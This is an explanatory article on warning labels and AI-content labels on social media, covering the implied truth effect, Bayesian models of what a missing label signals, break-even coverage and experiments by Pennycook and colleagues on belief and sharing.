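# Fact-checker warnings, untagged false headlines and the labelling of AI-generated misinformation

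## What the labels say and who applies them

Social media companies label some posts. A warning label is a notice that the claim in a post is false or disputed. An AI label is a notice that someone made or altered the content with artificial intelligence, whether or not the content is true. Neither kind reaches every post it should, so readers also see many unlabelled posts, and they may conclude that these are probably fine because nobody has flagged them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reported experiments in which warnings on some headlines increased belief in the headlines without one, and gave that name to the increase. If AI labels work the same way, people will more often take unlabelled pictures and videos for real, which would be an implied authenticity effect.

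A feed might contain five posts. The first is a headline claiming that nicotine cures neurological disorders, with a notice that fact-checkers dispute this. The second falsely alleges voter fraud in New York's mayoral election but has no notice. The third, also without a notice, correctly reports that a river has flooded a town. The last two are AI-generated pictures of the flood, only one of which is labelled "AI info". A reader who has learned to look for notices sees no difference between the fraud story and the flood report, and takes the unlabelled picture for a photograph.

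### Truth and origin

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from how the content was made. True and false claims both appear in AI-generated content and in content made without AI.

| | Media made without AI | Media made or altered with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | A press photograph of the flooded town with a correct caption. Neither label applies. | An AI-made picture of water in the streets above an accurate report of the flood. Only the AI label applies. |
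| **False claim** | A real photograph of an old flood in another country, with a caption that dates it to today. Only the warning label applies. | An AI-made video of a dam bursting, presented as news, when no dam has burst. Both labels apply. |

Even a perfect system of AI labels would miss an old photograph with a misleading new caption. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, points out that AI-made content need not mislead, and that content made without AI may be both inaccurate and harmful. The amount of AI used in a post is also a poor guide to whether it misleads. Leibowicz gives the example of a fake video from 2024 in which President Biden appeared to curse opponents under the logo of a PBS news programme. Someone could get a similar result by generating a single profanity and leaving the rest of the recording unchanged.

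Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had the opposite problem that year. Its new "Made with AI" label also appeared on photos that people had used an AI tool to edit only slightly, for example to extend a background. These people saw the label as a punishment and objected, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". A label that only described the software used would hardly have bothered them, so they evidently expected their audience to read it as a comment on their honesty.

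Label designers can choose between process-based labels, which describe how content was made ("AI-generated"), and harm-based labels, which warn that it may deceive ("Misleading" or "Manipulated"). Harm-based labels require somebody to judge the message, while process-based labels require only a fact about production, which software can sometimes read from the file. Leibowicz thinks avoiding that judgment is much of the appeal of process-based labels to lawmakers, who would rather not give a few platforms more power to judge what people post. But process-based labels leave readers to work out for themselves whether the content is true, and its origin is a poor guide to that.

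European law's definition of a deepfake concerns both origin and truth, since it covers realistic content that falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI labels on four large platforms, discusses the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, in which "authentic" refers to the source or creation process and "truthful" refers to whether the content is true.

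On Meta's platforms, an AI label can also exempt a post from some fact-checking. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, lists Meta's fact-checking exemptions in a March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. They include the authenticity of digitally created or edited media that already carry one of Meta's AI labels or watermarks. Fact-checkers could presumably still rate a false claim in the caption.

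### From the disputed flag to community notes

Facebook introduced its first fact-checkers' warnings in December 2016, the month after the US presidential election. *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016) describes the procedure. Facebook used reports from users and other signals to identify suspicious stories, then sent them to outside fact-checking organisations that had signed a common code of principles. If the fact-checkers found a story fake, Facebook flagged it as disputed and linked to their explanation. People could still share the story, but they saw a warning when they did. Facebook might also rank it lower in the feed, and nobody could turn it into an advertisement. The tag read "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", and Pennycook and colleagues copied it for their first experiment.

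Facebook dropped its "disputed" tag in December 2017, after a year, and began to show fact-checks as "Related Articles" beneath the false story instead. Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, gave two reasons. Academic research suggested that a strong image such as a red flag could entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct, and in Facebook's own tests false stories got fewer shares with Related Articles than with the flag. But Pennycook and colleagues list several later studies that looked for this entrenching effect and did not find it, and in their own experiment the tag modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried it.

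Facebook also had more mundane reasons for dropping the flag, and they matter more for this subject. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Getting Rid Of Its Fact-Checking Label* reports that the flag went only on stories that at least two fact-checkers had rated completely false, which took three days on average. It worked only on links, so false photos and videos could not be flagged. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the outlet of a long-standing worry that Facebook was not using the flags widely. In this field's terms, the flags had low coverage, meaning that only a small share of the items that deserved a label got one.

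Facebook returned to blunt warnings in October 2019, ahead of the next presidential election. The new label read "False Information", as Nieman Lab's *Facebook is just gonna come out and start calling fake news fake* (2019) reported. Facebook placed it over the post, so users saw the warning before the content, whereas the earlier notice had appeared underneath (Fortune, 2019). The label linked to the fact-checkers' assessment.

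On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, short comments that users write and rate. Meta modelled these on the system of the same name on Elon Musk's platform X, according to the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). Meta kept the fact-checkers outside the United States, and the Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed their contracts for 2026 with less money.

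In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Users do not see the notes during the tests, and fact-checking continues, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta hopes the notes will eventually make fact-checkers unnecessary there, but it has given no timeline. The Oversight Board objected at once, partly because notes often rely on fact-checks, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports. A Facebook user in Mexico can therefore still see a fact-checker's warning, but a user in Texas can see only a note, if there is one.

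Meta says its US Community Notes programme has more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, which Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates as 0.036 notes per contributor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. The nicotine and voter-fraud claims in the feed above come from that analysis, which found Instagram posts making such claims without a note. Meta responds that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old US programme. Both figures can be right, because contributors annotate different posts from the ones fact-checkers pick. Coverage then depends on who decides which posts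 deserve a label, and Meta's total does not settle that question.

### Who makes the judgement

The labeller is whoever makes the judgement behind a label, which need not be the company that displays it. There are six main kinds.

**Fact-checkers** choose a claim, research it and publish a reasoned verdict, which the platform turns into a label. Meta asks its partners to prioritise claims that are "timely, trending and consequential", and it exempts opinion and politicians' speech. A rating of "false", "altered" or "partly false" can also lower a post's position in the feed.

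**Crowds** add notes to posts by agreement. On Meta's platforms, a contributor writes a note with a supporting link, and other contributors rate it as helpful or not. An algorithm publishes the note once enough people who usually disagree, judging only by their past ratings, have rated it helpful. Most notes are never published. The Oversight Board cites a study of X in which 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Contributors may also annotate opinions and politicians' posts, and a note does not lower a post's ranking. A helpful note may add context to a post without calling it false, so only some notes are warning labels in the strict sense.

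**The person posting** can disclose the use of AI by choosing a label at upload, though someone who wants to deceive has little reason to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026 that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require disclosure for realistic content, but Instagram's rule excludes still images. X offers the option without requiring it.

**Provenance data and watermarks** come from the tool that made the content. The tool records the file's origin in its metadata, often in the C2PA format, or hides a pattern in the image itself, as Google's SynthID does. A platform that looks for these signals can add an AI label automatically. However, metadata is easy to remove. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, they found that the platforms had stripped most of it after upload.

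**Statistical detectors** need no such signal. They are models trained on examples of real and AI-made media, and they estimate from the pixels or sound how likely a new item is to be AI-made. The platform then labels items that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more AI-made content but also puts AI labels on more genuine photographs. YouTube mentions an internal detection system but has published no details of how it works.

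**Language models** can check headlines in place of human fact-checkers. The model receives a headline, perhaps with search results, and returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. This takes seconds, while the disputed flag took days, so a platform could in principle check every headline this way, though the verdicts may be wrong.

Only fact-checkers, crowds and language models can judge whether a claim is true. The other methods just show where content came from. But fact-checkers can also rate a picture as altered, and crowds often point out AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of annotated posts on X in which 11% of the notes referred to AI generation.

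### What the studies measure

Researchers who test labels mostly measure one of five things. Perceived accuracy is how true a person thinks a claim is. Pennycook and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of each headline's claim with one of four answers, from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Perceived authenticity is how far a person believes that a picture or recording is real. Sharing intention is what people say they would share. In the same experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked whether participants would consider sharing the story online (no, maybe or yes). Actual sharing is what users share on a live platform. Discernment is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones, or the same difference for sharing.

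An AI-generated picture can show an event that happened. If the town did flood, an AI label on the flood picture should make readers less likely to believe that it is a photograph, but not less likely to believe that the town flooded. A study that measures only whether readers think the picture is authentic would not show whether the label also made them doubt the flood.

Belief and sharing don't always change together either, since people also share things out of amusement or anger. In the first experiment of Pennycook and colleagues, with 5,271 participants, the tags shifted accuracy ratings, but their effects on sharing intentions were too small to be statistically significant. The researchers suspected that rating each headline's accuracy immediately before the sharing question may have changed participants' answers. In a second experiment, they asked about sharing without first asking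 about accuracy, and the tags did affect sharing intentions.

Actual sharing is the outcome platforms care about, but it is the hardest to interpret. Facebook warned users when they went to share a flagged story and often ranked the story lower in the feed. Lyons put the typical loss of traffic from demotion at 80%. If a flagged story gets fewer shares, most of the drop may come from people who never saw the story.

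Discernment needs the most careful interpretation, because it can improve even as false headlines without warnings become more credible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any labels readers rate false headlines at 0.30 and true ones at 0.60, so discernment is 0.30. A platform then puts warnings on half of the false headlines. Ratings of those fall to 0.20, while ratings of the other false headlines rise to 0.34 and ratings of the true ones rise to 0.64. The average for false headlines is now 0.27, so discernment has risen to 0.37. If labels instead caused general distrust, lowering the original ratings of true and false headlines alike by 0.10, discernment would stay at 0.30.

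## What a missing label should tell a reasoning reader

Pennycook and colleagues argue that taking a missing warning as a good sign can be sound reasoning. They use a Bayesian model, which calculates how far a person should revise a belief given new evidence. According to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, David Rand, one of the four researchers, called the inference "actually perfectly rational" because readers cannot tell whether fact-checkers have verified an untagged story or have not yet checked it.

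### The model

The person in the model starts with some belief that a headline is true, which Bayesians call the prior. They also have beliefs about how likely fact-checkers were to check the headline, and how likely they were to get it wrong if they did. Let p be the prior and q the chance that fact-checkers checked the headline. Let s be the detection rate, the chance that a false headline gets a warning if they check it, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a true one does. A true headline then escapes a warning with probability 1 − qf, and a false one with probability 1 − qs. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees no warning should believe the headline with probability

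p(1 − qf) / [p(1 − qf) + (1 − p)(1 − qs)]

This is higher than p whenever s is higher than f. For this to hold, the reader only has to think that fact-checkers do some checking and are more likely to flag a false headline than a true one.

Suppose that half of 1,000 headlines are true (p = 0.5) and that fact-checkers check a fifth of them (q = 0.2), 100 true and 100 false. They catch 90% of the false headlines they check (s = 0.9) and wrongly flag 2% of the true ones (f = 0.02), so they put warnings on 90 false headlines and 2 true ones. That leaves 498 true and 410 false headlines without a warning, so a reader should assign a probability of 0.55 to an unlabelled headline being true, up from 0.50.

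A headline with a warning has only a 2% chance of being true (2 out of 92), and would even if the fact-checkers worked twice as fast. But the chance that a headline without a warning is true depends heavily on how many headlines they check. Suppose a language model checks all 1,000 headlines (q = 1), with the same detection rate but more false alarms (f = 0.1). Then 450 true and 50 false headlines have no warning, so a reader should give an unlabelled headline a 90% chance of being true.

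The 50 false headlines that the language model missed are now far more credible than they were without any labels. That is an acceptable drawback if the model really catches 90% of false headlines. If it catches only half, it misses 250 and just 64% of the unlabelled headlines are true, but a reader who trusts the advertised detection rate will still think 90% of them are.

In a 2019 working version of their paper, Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect "the necessary consequence of Bayesian belief updating". In the published version, they say only that such updating "can lead to" it. The stronger wording is right for a reader who reasons as the model assumes. Before looking for a label, such a reader cannot expect the search to raise or lower their belief on average, because they should then have changed their belief already. So if a warning would lower their belief, its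 absence has to raise it. In the first example, belief falls by 48 percentage points for each of 92 headlines and rises by about 5 for each of the other 908, so the changes cancel out.

The inference would also have been correct in the experiments. In the first, participants in the warning group saw 12 true headlines and 12 false ones, and six of the false ones were tagged. Two-thirds of the untagged headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines. The measured rise in belief was only about one point on a 100-point scale, so if anything people gave the missing tag too little weight.

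### Labels for true headlines

One remedy in the model is to add verification labels, which mark claims that fact-checkers have found true. If every headline they check gets either a warning or a verification label, an unlabelled headline is one they have not checked. In the first example, that leaves 400 true and 400 false headlines without a label, and belief returns to 0.50. In the algebra, true and false headlines both go unlabelled with probability 1 − q, which cancels out and leaves p.

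This works only if fact-checkers are equally likely to check true and false headlines. That was effectively the case in the second experiment of Pennycook and colleagues, where the researchers labelled three-quarters of each. But Facebook sent its fact-checkers stories that already looked suspicious. Suppose they check 100 of the 500 false headlines but only 10 of the 500 true ones. That leaves 490 true and 400 false headlines unlabelled, so belief in an unlabelled headline is back at 0.55 despite the verification labels. To remove the effect, fact-checkers would have to spend much of their time confirming headlines that nobody doubts.

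### When readers overestimate coverage

A rise in belief in unlabelled headlines does no harm overall if readers correctly estimate how much fact-checkers check. In the first example, the average belief in false headlines falls from 0.50 to 0.45, because belief in the 90 with a warning falls by much more in total than belief in the other 410 rises. The average always falls for a Bayesian reader whose estimates of p, q, s and f are correct.

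A missing label can mislead readers who overestimate how many headlines are checked. Suppose a reader thinks fact-checkers check 80% of headlines when they check only 20%. This reader believes unlabelled headlines with probability 0.78, although only 55% of them are true. The reader's average belief in false headlines is 0.64, higher than it would be without labels.

Readers of a real feed have little information for estimating what share of headlines fact-checkers have checked. In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that this share was 75%, but social media users rarely get such a figure. Counting the warnings in a feed does not help much either, because a large number could mean that fact-checkers are thorough or that there is a lot of false news. In the first experiment, where participants got no figure, 21.5% of those asked thought that the untagged headlines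 had been checked and verified.

### From origin to truth

Pennycook and colleagues' model covers warnings. The extension to AI labels below is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI label describes an item's origin, so judging accuracy from a missing label takes two steps. The reader first infers that the unlabelled item is less likely to be AI-made. If AI-made items are false more often than others, the reader can then infer that the item is also less likely to be false.

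*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) objects that treating an AI label as a sign of inaccuracy means "collapsing form with intent". But an item's origin can still be evidence about its truth if false claims are more common among the AI-made items in a feed. If false claims are equally common among AI-made and human-made items, and the platform labels true and false AI-made items at the same rate, a missing AI label is no evidence of whether an item is true.

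Suppose 40 of the 100 items in a feed are AI-made, and 24 of these (60%) are false. Of the 60 human-made items, 12 (20%) are false, so 36% of the feed is false overall. The table shows what remains unlabelled under different labelling policies.

| Which AI-made items get a label | Share of unlabelled items that are AI-made | Share of unlabelled items that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 36% |
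| 33%, at random | 31% | 32% |
| 90%, at random | 6% | 23% |
| All | 0% | 20% |
| 10% of false ones, 70% of true ones | 31% | 39% |

If the platform labels 33% of AI-made items but a reader assumes it labels 90%, the reader will expect about 23% of unlabelled items to be false, when about 32% are, and 6% to be AI-made, when 31% are. The error about origin is much larger because origin only partly predicts truth. The rate of falsehood is 40 percentage points higher among AI-made items than among other items, so a 10-point error about origin produces a 4-point error about truth. If people reason this way, experiments should find that AI labels on some pictures have a larger effect on whether people think the other pictures are real than on whether they believe the claims that go with them.

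Even if the platform labelled every AI-made item, a fifth of the unlabelled items would still be false. These falsehoods would gain credibility from the labelling, but could never get an AI label because they are human-made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI labels made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

### When deceivers avoid the label

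AI-made items are not labelled at random, especially when the person posting them decides whether to add the label. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators who face this decision. Viewers in the model discount content with an AI label, and they discount it further if the platform catches a creator who hid the use of AI. The platform can also impose a penalty, but its detector is imperfect, so a creator has to weigh a certain loss from disclosure against the risk of a larger loss from being caught.

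Disclosure is a particular problem for someone who wants to deceive. A fake video of a dam bursting is not much use once viewers know it is fake, while an AI-made picture above an accurate flood report can still be useful when labelled. Deceivers also have more reason to remove metadata and to look for tools that add none.

In the last row of the table, the platform labels 10% of the deceptive AI-made items (taking these to be all the false ones) and 70% of the harmless ones. Its overall coverage is 34%, almost the same as in the second row, but about 39% of unlabelled items are false, compared with 36% of the whole feed. A missing label should therefore make a reader slightly less inclined to believe the claim. It is still a reason to think that the picture is human-made, because 31% of unlabelled items are AI-made, compared with 40% of the whole feed. Only 18% of the labelled items are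 false, which makes them a little more reliable than the human-made ones.

The original formula gives the same answer if s and f stand for the shares of false and true items that get an AI label and q is 1. Under this policy, 7% of false items and 17.5% of true items get a label, so s is below f and a missing label makes an item more likely to be false. If the platform still labelled 70% of harmless items, it would have to label at least 26% of deceptive ones before a missing label made an item more likely to be true.

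A standard argument in economics suggests that readers would see through this. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality, the next best disclose theirs so as not to be taken for worse, and eventually buyers assume the worst of any seller who says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this argument in a laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. In a 2015 working paper on the same experiments, Jin and colleagues point out that the argument requires consumers to have correct beliefs about undisclosed information.

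Readers probably find a missing AI label even harder to interpret. An honest seller has something to show, but an AI label is itself the unfavourable news, so a photographer with a genuine picture has nothing to disclose and posts without a label, as a deceiver does. Readers also seldom find out later that an unlabelled picture was fake, so they get little feedback that might teach them to be suspicious.

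### Break-even coverage

A platform that labels only some false items lowers belief in those and may raise belief in the rest. Let c be the share of false items that get a label. Let D be the direct effect, the amount of belief that a labelled false item loses, and S the spillover, the amount that an unlabelled false item gains. Average belief in false items then changes by (1 − c)S − cD. This is zero when

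c = S / (S + D)

which is the break-even coverage. Below it, labels increase belief in false items on average. In the earlier invented example of discernment, false headlines with a warning lost 10 points and the others gained 4, so the break-even coverage was 4/14, or 29%. The platform had labelled half of its false headlines and was comfortably above that.

The formula is an illustration, but its results are close to an estimate Pennycook and colleagues made from their own data. They estimated that warnings would increase the average perceived accuracy and spread of fake news if fewer than one-third of false headlines were tagged. Their sharing results for false headlines give a break-even coverage of 32%. They also describe the spillover as roughly a third of the direct effect, which would put break-even coverage at 25%.

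Labels can improve discernment even when coverage is below break-even. If true items gain the same S as unlabelled false ones, discernment rises by c(S + D), which is positive at any coverage. A platform could therefore correctly report that its labels help people tell true headlines from false ones, even though those people believe more false headlines than before.

For AI labels, c must be the share of all false items that get a label, including false items made without AI. In the feed above, labelling a random 33% of AI-made items covers only 22% of false items, and the policy that mostly misses deceivers covers 7%. Labelling every AI-made item would cover two-thirds.

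The formula assumes that people see every false item equally often. But a warning may arrive late. If 40% of false posts eventually get one, but only after three-quarters of their views, only 10% of views of false posts come with a warning. The formula also covers only belief, so it leaves out the benefit of demotion, where a platform shows a flagged post to fewer people.

It also assumes that S and D stay the same as coverage changes, which conflicts with the Bayesian model, where the spillover grows with perceived coverage. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the implied truth effect may be smaller if people think that most headlines go unchecked. For a Bayesian reader with correct beliefs, the break-even coverage equals the share of all headlines, true and false, that carry a warning. In the first example, break-even is 9%, and 18% of false headlines carry a warning. Such a reader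 is above break-even whenever fact-checkers flag false headlines more often than true ones. For the reader who thought that fact-checkers check 80% of headlines, the break-even coverage is 37%, well above the actual 18%.

### What the model leaves out

Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many participants in their first experiment overlooked the "disputed" tag or did not understand it. Readers who ignore labels altogether reduce the direct effect and the spillover in the same proportion, so they don't change the break-even coverage.

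A more serious omission is that people may check less for themselves once a platform starts checking for them. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2024) models users who like to share true and interesting stories but must make an effort to spot false ones. When the platform flags more false stories, users put less effort into judging the others, so they share more of the false ones it missed. In some cases, flagging a small share of false stories leaves the platform with more false news than flagging none.

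A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. For a given mix of stories, the best level of attention in their model is proportional to the chance that a false story goes unflagged. Suppose users catch 70% of false stories when the platform flags none, so 30% get through. If the platform flags 10% of false stories, users catch only 63% of the rest, and 33% of all false stories get through. The platform would have to flag more than 57% to do better than with no flags. Users here know exactly how much the platform flags, so labels can backfire even when nobody overestimates coverage. Users are also acting sensibly, since attention takes effort and they are saving it where they need it less.

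The simple model also treats the prior as fixed, but labels may make people more suspicious of everything in the feed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Participants trusted a profile less when it was attributed to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Labelling some posts could lead a platform's users to believe the same about their feed. Their suspicion could also hide the implied truth effect from researchers. In the first worked example, if seeing warnings lowered the prior from 0.50 to 0.45, the missing warning would raise belief in an unlabelled headline back to 0.50. An experiment comparing this belief with that of a group who saw no labels would find no effect, even though every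 reader had taken the missing warning as evidence that the headline was true.

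## Experiments on false headlines left without a warning

In the Bayesian model, a missing warning makes a headline more believable, but only experiments can show by how much. Pennycook and colleagues ran an accuracy experiment, in which people judged how accurate headlines were, and a sharing experiment, in which people chose which headlines they would share.

### Belief and the "Disputed" tag

The accuracy experiment ran in July and August 2017, while Facebook was still using its "disputed" flag. The researchers recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, over five sessions with the same design. Participants rated 24 political headlines presented like Facebook posts, each with a picture, an opening sentence and a source. Twelve were accurate stories from mainstream outlets, and twelve were fabrications that the fact-checking site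 Snopes had debunked. The control group saw no warnings. In the warning group, six of the false headlines carried the "disputed" tag. The tagged headlines varied by participant, so every false headline appeared with a tag for some people and without one for others.

The important comparison is between the two groups' ratings of the same untagged headline. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so if the warning group rates the headline higher, the tags on other headlines are the likely cause.

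On the scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the warning group, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines, none of which had a tag, averaged 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the warning group. In a regression on all the ratings, the warning effect was −0.032 and the implied truth effect was +0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). One step on the four-answer scale is 0.33, so these effects are equivalent to one in ten ratings of tagged headlines moving down a step and one in thirty ratings of untagged headlines moving up a step.

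An effect this small deserves some suspicion, particularly because the researchers departed from the analysis they had registered in advance, but that analysis leads to the same conclusions. They had planned to average each participant's ratings and compare the groups, then learned that this method can give biased results. If anything, the published estimate is slightly low, because it includes untagged headlines that participants saw before any tag. Headlines appeared in random order, so this happened with about one in seven of the untagged ones. Leaving them out should raise the implied truth effect to about 0.013.

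Warning tags lowered belief by 0.043 for false headlines that suited the participant's politics and by 0.023 for those that did not (the paper seems to print the two averages behind the second figure in the wrong order). If people dismissed warnings about stories they wanted to believe, one would expect the first figure to be the smaller. The implied truth effect was about the same whether or not a headline suited the participant's politics, and whether it was true or false.

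The tags helped overall. With half of the false headlines tagged, average belief in all false headlines fell from 0.220 to 0.208 and belief in true headlines rose, so discernment increased from 0.310 to 0.334.

The researchers also asked some people in the warning group how they had interpreted the untagged headlines. Of these, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headlines, 28.3% gave another answer, and only about half said that nobody had checked them yet.

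### Sharing and the "FALSE" stamp

For the sharing experiment, in February 2019, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture so that nobody could miss the warning, and explained beforehand what it meant. They wanted participants who might spread political stories, so of 2,991 recruits they turned away the 1,406 who had no social media account or would never share political content. After a few more exclusions, 1,568 remained. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook.

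The control group saw no stamps, and the warning group saw a "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. The third group saw those warnings and also a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing. The two bottom rows are averages calculated from the others.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
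|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a "FALSE" stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a "TRUE" stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, they nearly halved the sharing of the headlines that carried them. But sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for true headlines. Having no stamp raised the odds of sharing by 26%, while a "TRUE" stamp in the other group raised them by 23%. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

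These effects are much larger than those in the accuracy experiment, and the instructions may be part of the reason. Pennycook and colleagues told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. They told the warning group that a headline without a stamp was either unchecked or checked and found true. Someone who believed this, and who thought half of all the headlines were true, should have given an unstamped headline an 80% chance of being true. That matches the actual proportion, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines. If Snopes had checked only 5% of the headlines, the same reasoning would have given 51%.

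Real coverage is far lower, so the sharing experiment probably overstates the effect for readers who realise how little fact-checkers check. Its result may be realistic for readers who think fact-checkers check nearly everything. In the accuracy experiment, participants had to guess, as people do on Facebook, and the spillover was tiny. But it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the instructions, because the two experiments also differed in the question, the prominence of the warning, the share of false headlines that carried one and the kind of participants.

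Both experiments have the usual limits of survey research. Participants had to respond to every headline, whereas people scrolling through a feed ignore most of them, and nobody actually shared anything. Pennycook and colleagues defend the sharing question by citing a study in which headlines that Mechanical Turk workers said they would share also got more tweets. All the false headlines were complete fabrications. The researchers suspect that warnings on such stories also lend credibility to slanted accounts of real events, which fact-checkers seldom label, but they did not test this.

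### Labels for headlines that are true

The "TRUE" stamps tested the remedy that the Bayesian model suggests. The remedy worked but overcorrected somewhat. People who saw the stamps were less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, by 2.9 points for false headlines and 5.7 points for true ones.

The model predicts no change, so something else must explain the result. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider things besides accuracy when they share, such as how sharing a false story would make them look. Another possibility is that a headline looks better next to others marked "FALSE" and worse next to others marked "TRUE", simply by contrast, without the reader drawing any conclusion about fact-checkers. This would explain both the original rise and the reversal.

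Participants' explanations suggest that the effect comes from an inference about fact-checkers rather than from contrast. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0% in the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps. But the researchers asked this after the sharing task, and people's accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable. A cleaner test would be to tell participants that nobody had checked any of the unstamped headlines. The effect should then disappear if it comes from inference, but remain if it comes from contrast.

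Adding verification labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by another four points. It also reduced the sharing of true headlines by about one point, and that decline was among true headlines that had not been verified.

A later experiment suggests that the benefit to confirmed claims can last. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, and questioned them again after the Games. Fact-checks of true statements improved people's accuracy judgements by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of study. This result applies only to statements that fact-checkers confirmed, so it offers no reassurance about true statements left unconfirmed.

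In practice there would be many of those. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at about 116,000 verdicts by 39 fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% were "true". Among organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. In the earlier invented example, where verification labels failed to remove the effect, fact-checkers checked 10 true headlines for every 100 false ones, which is close to the real mix.

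Contributors to Community Notes on X can write notes explaining that a post is not misleading, but X has a rule against displaying these notes under posts. They make up about a fifth of the 3.1 million notes written so far. Wack and Warren collected posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Contributors had written 2,981 "not misleading" notes on these posts, and raters found them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading. X says it plans to make "not misleading" notes eligible for display.

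Fact-checkers could also publish more confirmations if they chose their claims differently. Wisconsin Watch, a local news organisation, answers its readers' questions with a yes or no, and 73.7% of its verdicts are "true". People who question Grok seem to have similar doubts, as Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict.

### Break-even coverage and the choice of scale

For the accuracy experiment, the break-even formula gives 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.032), or 26%. For false headlines in the sharing experiment, the spillover is 6.4 points and the direct effect is 13.7 points, so the formula gives the 32% mentioned earlier.

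Pennycook and colleagues say that the implied truth effect was roughly a third of the warning effect in both experiments. For false headlines in the sharing experiment, it was nearly half when measured in percentage points. The "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%, while leaving a headline unstamped when others were stamped raised it from 29.8% to 36.2%. The proportion is smaller in log-odds, the scale used in the researchers' logistic regression. The odds are the chance that someone shares a headline divided by the chance that they don't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The warning effect divided the odds by 2.2, and the implied truth effect multiplied them by 1.34. These are changes of 0.79 and 0.29 in log-odds, so the implied truth effect is 37% of the warning effect on this scale.

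The reason is that a change of one percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near 0% than near 50%. The warning moved sharing towards 0% and the missing warning moved it towards 50%, so log-odds make the warning look more powerful by comparison. Putting the log-odds into the formula gives a break-even of 27%. But 32% is the better figure for a platform that wants to know how many false stories people will share, because that requires adding up percentages, and log-odds do not add up in that way.

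Belief ratings have a similar problem, because turning four answers into a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the steps between them are equal. A move from "not at all accurate" to "not very accurate" counts as much as a move from there to "somewhat accurate", although only the second turns a disbeliever into a believer. If warnings mostly lower ratings at the bottom of the scale, while missing warnings raise them in the middle, the break-even point for the number of believers would be higher than 26%.

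Neither figure is precise. Even if the warning effect in the accuracy experiment was exactly 0.032, the break-even could be anywhere from 13% to 35%, based on the confidence interval for the implied truth effect. Using only the average ratings of false headlines gives a break-even of 21%.

A more basic difficulty is that no participant in these experiments saw a feed with coverage below break-even. Coverage was 50% in one experiment and 75% in the other, and in both the warnings had the intended effect on false headlines as a whole. The conclusion that warnings do harm at low coverage is therefore an extrapolation, and the spillover may shrink when readers think that most headlines go unchecked.

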